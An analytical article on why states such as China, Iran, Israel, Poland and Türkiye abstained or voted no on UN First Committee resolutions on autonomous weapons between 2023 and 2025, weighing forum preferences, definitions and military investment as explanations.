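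This definition helps explain why China abstained despite wanting a treaty. In 2025 it told the committee that states should agree on the defining characteristics of LAWS and then negotiate a legally binding instrument "on that basis". A treaty built on China's definition would barely restrict its own military programmes. By voting yes, China would have endorsed concerns about a much larger class of weapons, including some that it considers acceptable. It cited this and its preference for the CCW as its reasons for abstaining on the whole text and on all 11 paragraphs that the committee voted on separately.

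China's position had been slightly more flexible in 2023. According to the United Nations record of that year's committee meeting, it voted for one of the 11 paragraphs, on the challenges and concerns that military uses of new technology raise. China's votes are consistent with two explanations for its insistence on settling the definition first. It may want a definition because a treaty needs a defined subject, or it may want to delay negotiations, which a state could do by disputing the definition for years.

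Iran's objection to the undefined terms stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, but some of its other reasons changed. In 2023 it also argued that human rights did not belong in a First Committee text, and it objected to a paragraph welcoming international and regional conferences, complaining that one event had deliberately excluded some states. In its 2025 explanation, Iran left out both points and added that the GGE was the most appropriate forum.

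Iran is not a party to the CCW, so it has no veto there and cannot share the motive that campaigners see behind Russia's preference for Geneva. Iran may instead expect the military powers in the GGE to prevent strict rules, though it has not told the committee this. Its caution also extends beyond the definition of LAWS. In the debate on the separate 2025 draft on AI in the military domain, Iran said it was premature to claim that humanitarian law and human rights law fully apply to AI, according to the United Nations transcript. It also warned against a few countries monopolising the technology.

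### Israel's move from abstention to no

In 2023 Israel abstained on the whole text and on every paragraph that the committee voted on separately. It abstained on the 2024 text as well, then voted no in 2025.

Israel said it voted no because of what it called "prejudgment language". It said the wording implied that the GGE's work would lead to discussions on a legal framework, which was "clearly not the mandate of the current group". It also told the committee that the resolution lacked the GGE's collaborative spirit, according to the United Nations transcript of 6 November 2025.

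The timing supports this explanation. Israel only abstained when the Assembly set up talks in New York, but voted no once OP3 mentioned future negotiations. It therefore seems to have objected more to the prospect of negotiations than to the use of a second forum. But Stop Killer Robots, which campaigned for negotiations, described the same text as "a modest approach" that tried to support the GGE's mandate without prejudging the outcome.

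Israel also hardened its position on the Arms Trade Treaty resolution that year. It abstained after voting yes in previous years, and blamed "blatant attempts to politicize" the treaty's meetings. OP3 gave Israel a specific reason to vote no, but Israel may also have been losing patience with UN disarmament texts generally.

### Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

Saudi Arabia's reasons are unknown. Reaching Critical Will does not list it among the states that explained their votes on autonomous weapons in 2024 or 2025. It abstained in every committee vote on individual paragraphs in 2023 and 2025. It was not following a common Gulf position, since Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar all voted yes in committee in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates did the same in 2024.

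The United Arab Emirates had been close to voting yes from the start. In the 2023 committee vote, it supported all four operative paragraphs, which contain everything the resolution would do, but abstained on the resolution as a whole. The only individual paragraphs it abstained on were three in the preamble, about the challenges of military technology, the dangers of autonomous weapons, and international and regional conferences.

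The United Arab Emirates did not explain its switch to a yes vote in either of the next two years. By 2025 the sponsors had added miscalculation and the worsening of conflicts and humanitarian crises to the list of dangers, so softer wording on the dangers cannot be the reason. The United Arab Emirates voted for the paragraph containing that list in committee, along with all the others. Its view of the risks may have changed, or it may have decided that objections to the preamble did not justify withholding support for the whole text.

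Türkiye made no separate statement on the 2025 draft, but it joined one that the United Kingdom delivered for 15 states. The group thanked Austria and the other sponsors for their "constructive engagement" and supported the draft's call for the GGE to complete its work. Türkiye then abstained on the whole text and on all 11 paragraphs, including paragraphs that almost every other member of the group supported. The reasons in the joint statement do not explain these abstentions.

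### The six eastern European abstentions of 2024

Reaching Critical Will records no separate explanation from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania or Ukraine for their abstentions in 2024. It lists a joint explanation that the United States delivered for a group of states but doesn't name those states, so some of the six may have joined that explanation.

The sponsors' changes to the text are the best available clue to whether the stated reasons explain the votes. The New York consultations were the main dispute in 2024. The 2025 text ordered no more of them, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania went back to voting yes.

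Those four also joined the British statement in 2025, as did Poland. The group said it supported the draft because the text recognised the importance of continued multilateral discussion and called on the GGE to finish. It also insisted that any future negotiations take place in the CCW and "not prejudge the nature of their outcome". The statement is the closest thing to a public explanation of why the four returned to supporting the resolution. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania still abstained on OP3, which suggests that they accepted the text as a whole despite doubts about its reference to negotiations.

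Poland had similar views but continued to abstain. The four paragraphs it did not support in committee, including the one on the 2026 agenda, all concern UN activity on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. It voted for OP3, so it does not seem to have objected to negotiations in Geneva.

Poland's position had hardened since 2023. That year it helped write the draft articles that the United States and five other allies preferred in the GGE. It also voted for the paragraph that put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's 2024 agenda, but abstained on the paragraphs about challenges and dangers. The 2024 consultations may have convinced Poland that the Assembly was building a second process, but Poland has not confirmed this.

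The war in Ukraine is another possible explanation. States close to Russia might not want to support texts that could lead to limits on useful weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave similar reasons in November 2025 for abstaining on the landmine treaty resolution. Lithuania told the committee that it "cannot accept unilateral constraints that would undermine its self-defense". All four had voted for the landmine resolution in committee in 2023.

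The war may have made these governments more cautious in 2024, but it does not explain their votes in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania supported the autonomous weapons resolution again in the same session in which they defended leaving the landmine treaty. Finland, which has a border of over 1,300 kilometres with Russia and was also leaving that treaty, never abstained on autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible because the autonomous weapons resolutions, unlike the landmine treaty, do not ban a weapon. Ukraine did not vote in 2025 and did not join the British statement, so its reasons remain unclear.

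### Does preferring the CCW decide a vote?

Almost every state that explained its position in 2025 supported the CCW as the place to deal with autonomous weapons. The table compares the main reasons governments gave that year with their committee votes.

| State or group | Position on the CCW | Main other objection | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Appropriate forum | Text confuses LAWS with autonomous weapons | Abstained |
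| India | Appropriate forum | Human rights law is outside the committee's subject | Yes |
| Iran | Most appropriate forum | Terms and scope are unclear | Abstained |
| Israel | Appropriate forum | Text prejudges the GGE's outcome | No |
| Poland and Türkiye | Only forum for negotiations | None in the joint statement | Abstained |
| Russia | Only suitable forum | No new law is needed | No |
| United Kingdom and 12 others | Only forum for negotiations | None in the joint statement | Yes |
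| United States | Strong support for the GGE | OP3 departs from what states agreed in the CCW | No |

The British group provides the clearest test because its 15 members approved the same wording. The members were Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Thirteen voted yes and two abstained, so a preference for the CCW cannot by itself explain an abstention.

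A preference for the CCW could still matter in combination with another reason. A government that merely prefers the CCW can accept a debate in the Assembly, while one that considers the Assembly's involvement harmful has a reason to abstain or vote no. Poland's votes on individual paragraphs fit the view that the Assembly's involvement is harmful. China and Iran also cited the dispute over definitions, which the 13 yes voters did not. Israel also objected to the reference to negotiations, but Japan and South Korea had doubts about the same paragraph and abstained on it, yet still voted for the resolution.

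South Africa showed in 2023 that a state could defend the GGE without abstaining on the whole text. It abstained on the paragraph requesting a report by the Secretary-General, because the CCW's parties had already made their views known and it expected the report to be costly. It then voted for the resolution as a whole because it thought the issue had needed attention for years. Separate paragraph votes gave the abstainers the same option every year, so wanting to protect the GGE does not explain why they abstained on the whole text.

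Argentina's votes show that a stated preference for the CCW can be a poor guide to how a state votes. In 2023 Argentina voted yes, saying that it shared the draft's goal and wanted to hear from states that do not usually take part in the CCW. It also recalled that it and other countries had proposed a binding protocol to the Convention. Two years later, in committee, it voted against OP3 and abstained on the resolution. It explained its votes on four other conventional weapons drafts that week, but not its votes on this one.

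### Does military investment decide a vote?

Human Rights Watch has observed that many of the abstaining states invest heavily in military AI. On this view, they abstain to stay free to develop weapons, and their arguments about forums and definitions are a pretext. The observation fits China, Israel and Türkiye, which are all leading makers of military drones.

However, investment does not distinguish the abstainers from the yes voters. The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea also invest heavily, but all three voted yes in 2023 and 2024. The United Arab Emirates moved from abstention to yes while its state-owned arms company, EDGE, continued to develop autonomous systems. Fiji and Nicaragua abstained in 2024, though neither is a significant developer of military AI.

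Investment also changes too slowly to explain most of the shifts in votes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania went from yes to abstention and back within two years. Their military programmes cannot have grown and shrunk that quickly, but the wording of the resolution changed every year.

Another weakness of the theory is that a yes vote restricted no weapons programme, so even a state that meant to resist a treaty later had little to lose by voting yes. If investment influences votes at all, the effect should be strongest on the paragraph about future negotiations, but the evidence there is mixed. In committee, Israel and the United States opposed that paragraph and South Korea abstained. Nepal and Paraguay, which are not major military powers, also abstained, while the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained.

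Military interests may still shape what governments are willing to negotiate. China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons, for example, would keep many future weapons outside any new rules. But yes voters, abstainers and opponents share these interests, so the interests alone cannot explain why they voted differently.

### What abstaining allows a state to do

More than 150 states voted yes, so neither an abstention nor a no vote could change the result. The choice between the two mattered only as a signal to other governments.

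A no vote rejects the resolution as a whole, while an abstention lets a state withhold approval without opposing the aim. This was especially useful to China because it could criticise the wording and still present itself as a supporter of a treaty. It also avoided siding with Russia, which opposed a treaty and had urged others to follow its example. Poland and Türkiye could thank the sponsors in the same week they declined to support the text, which would have been harder to reconcile with a no vote.

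Abstaining also makes it easier to change position later. Of the 15 states that abstained in the 2024 plenary, at least five voted yes in 2025, six abstained again and Israel voted no. A government that moves from abstention to yes can point to improved wording, as India did when it thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. The sponsors also have more reason to negotiate with a state that has not rejected the text.

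An abstention without an explanation is hard to interpret. Saudi Arabia's could mean that it disliked the definition of autonomous weapons, preferred to handle the issue in Geneva, wanted to protect its military plans, or did not consider the subject important enough to take a side. A no vote without an explanation, such as Burundi's in 2025, at least shows that the government opposed the resolution.
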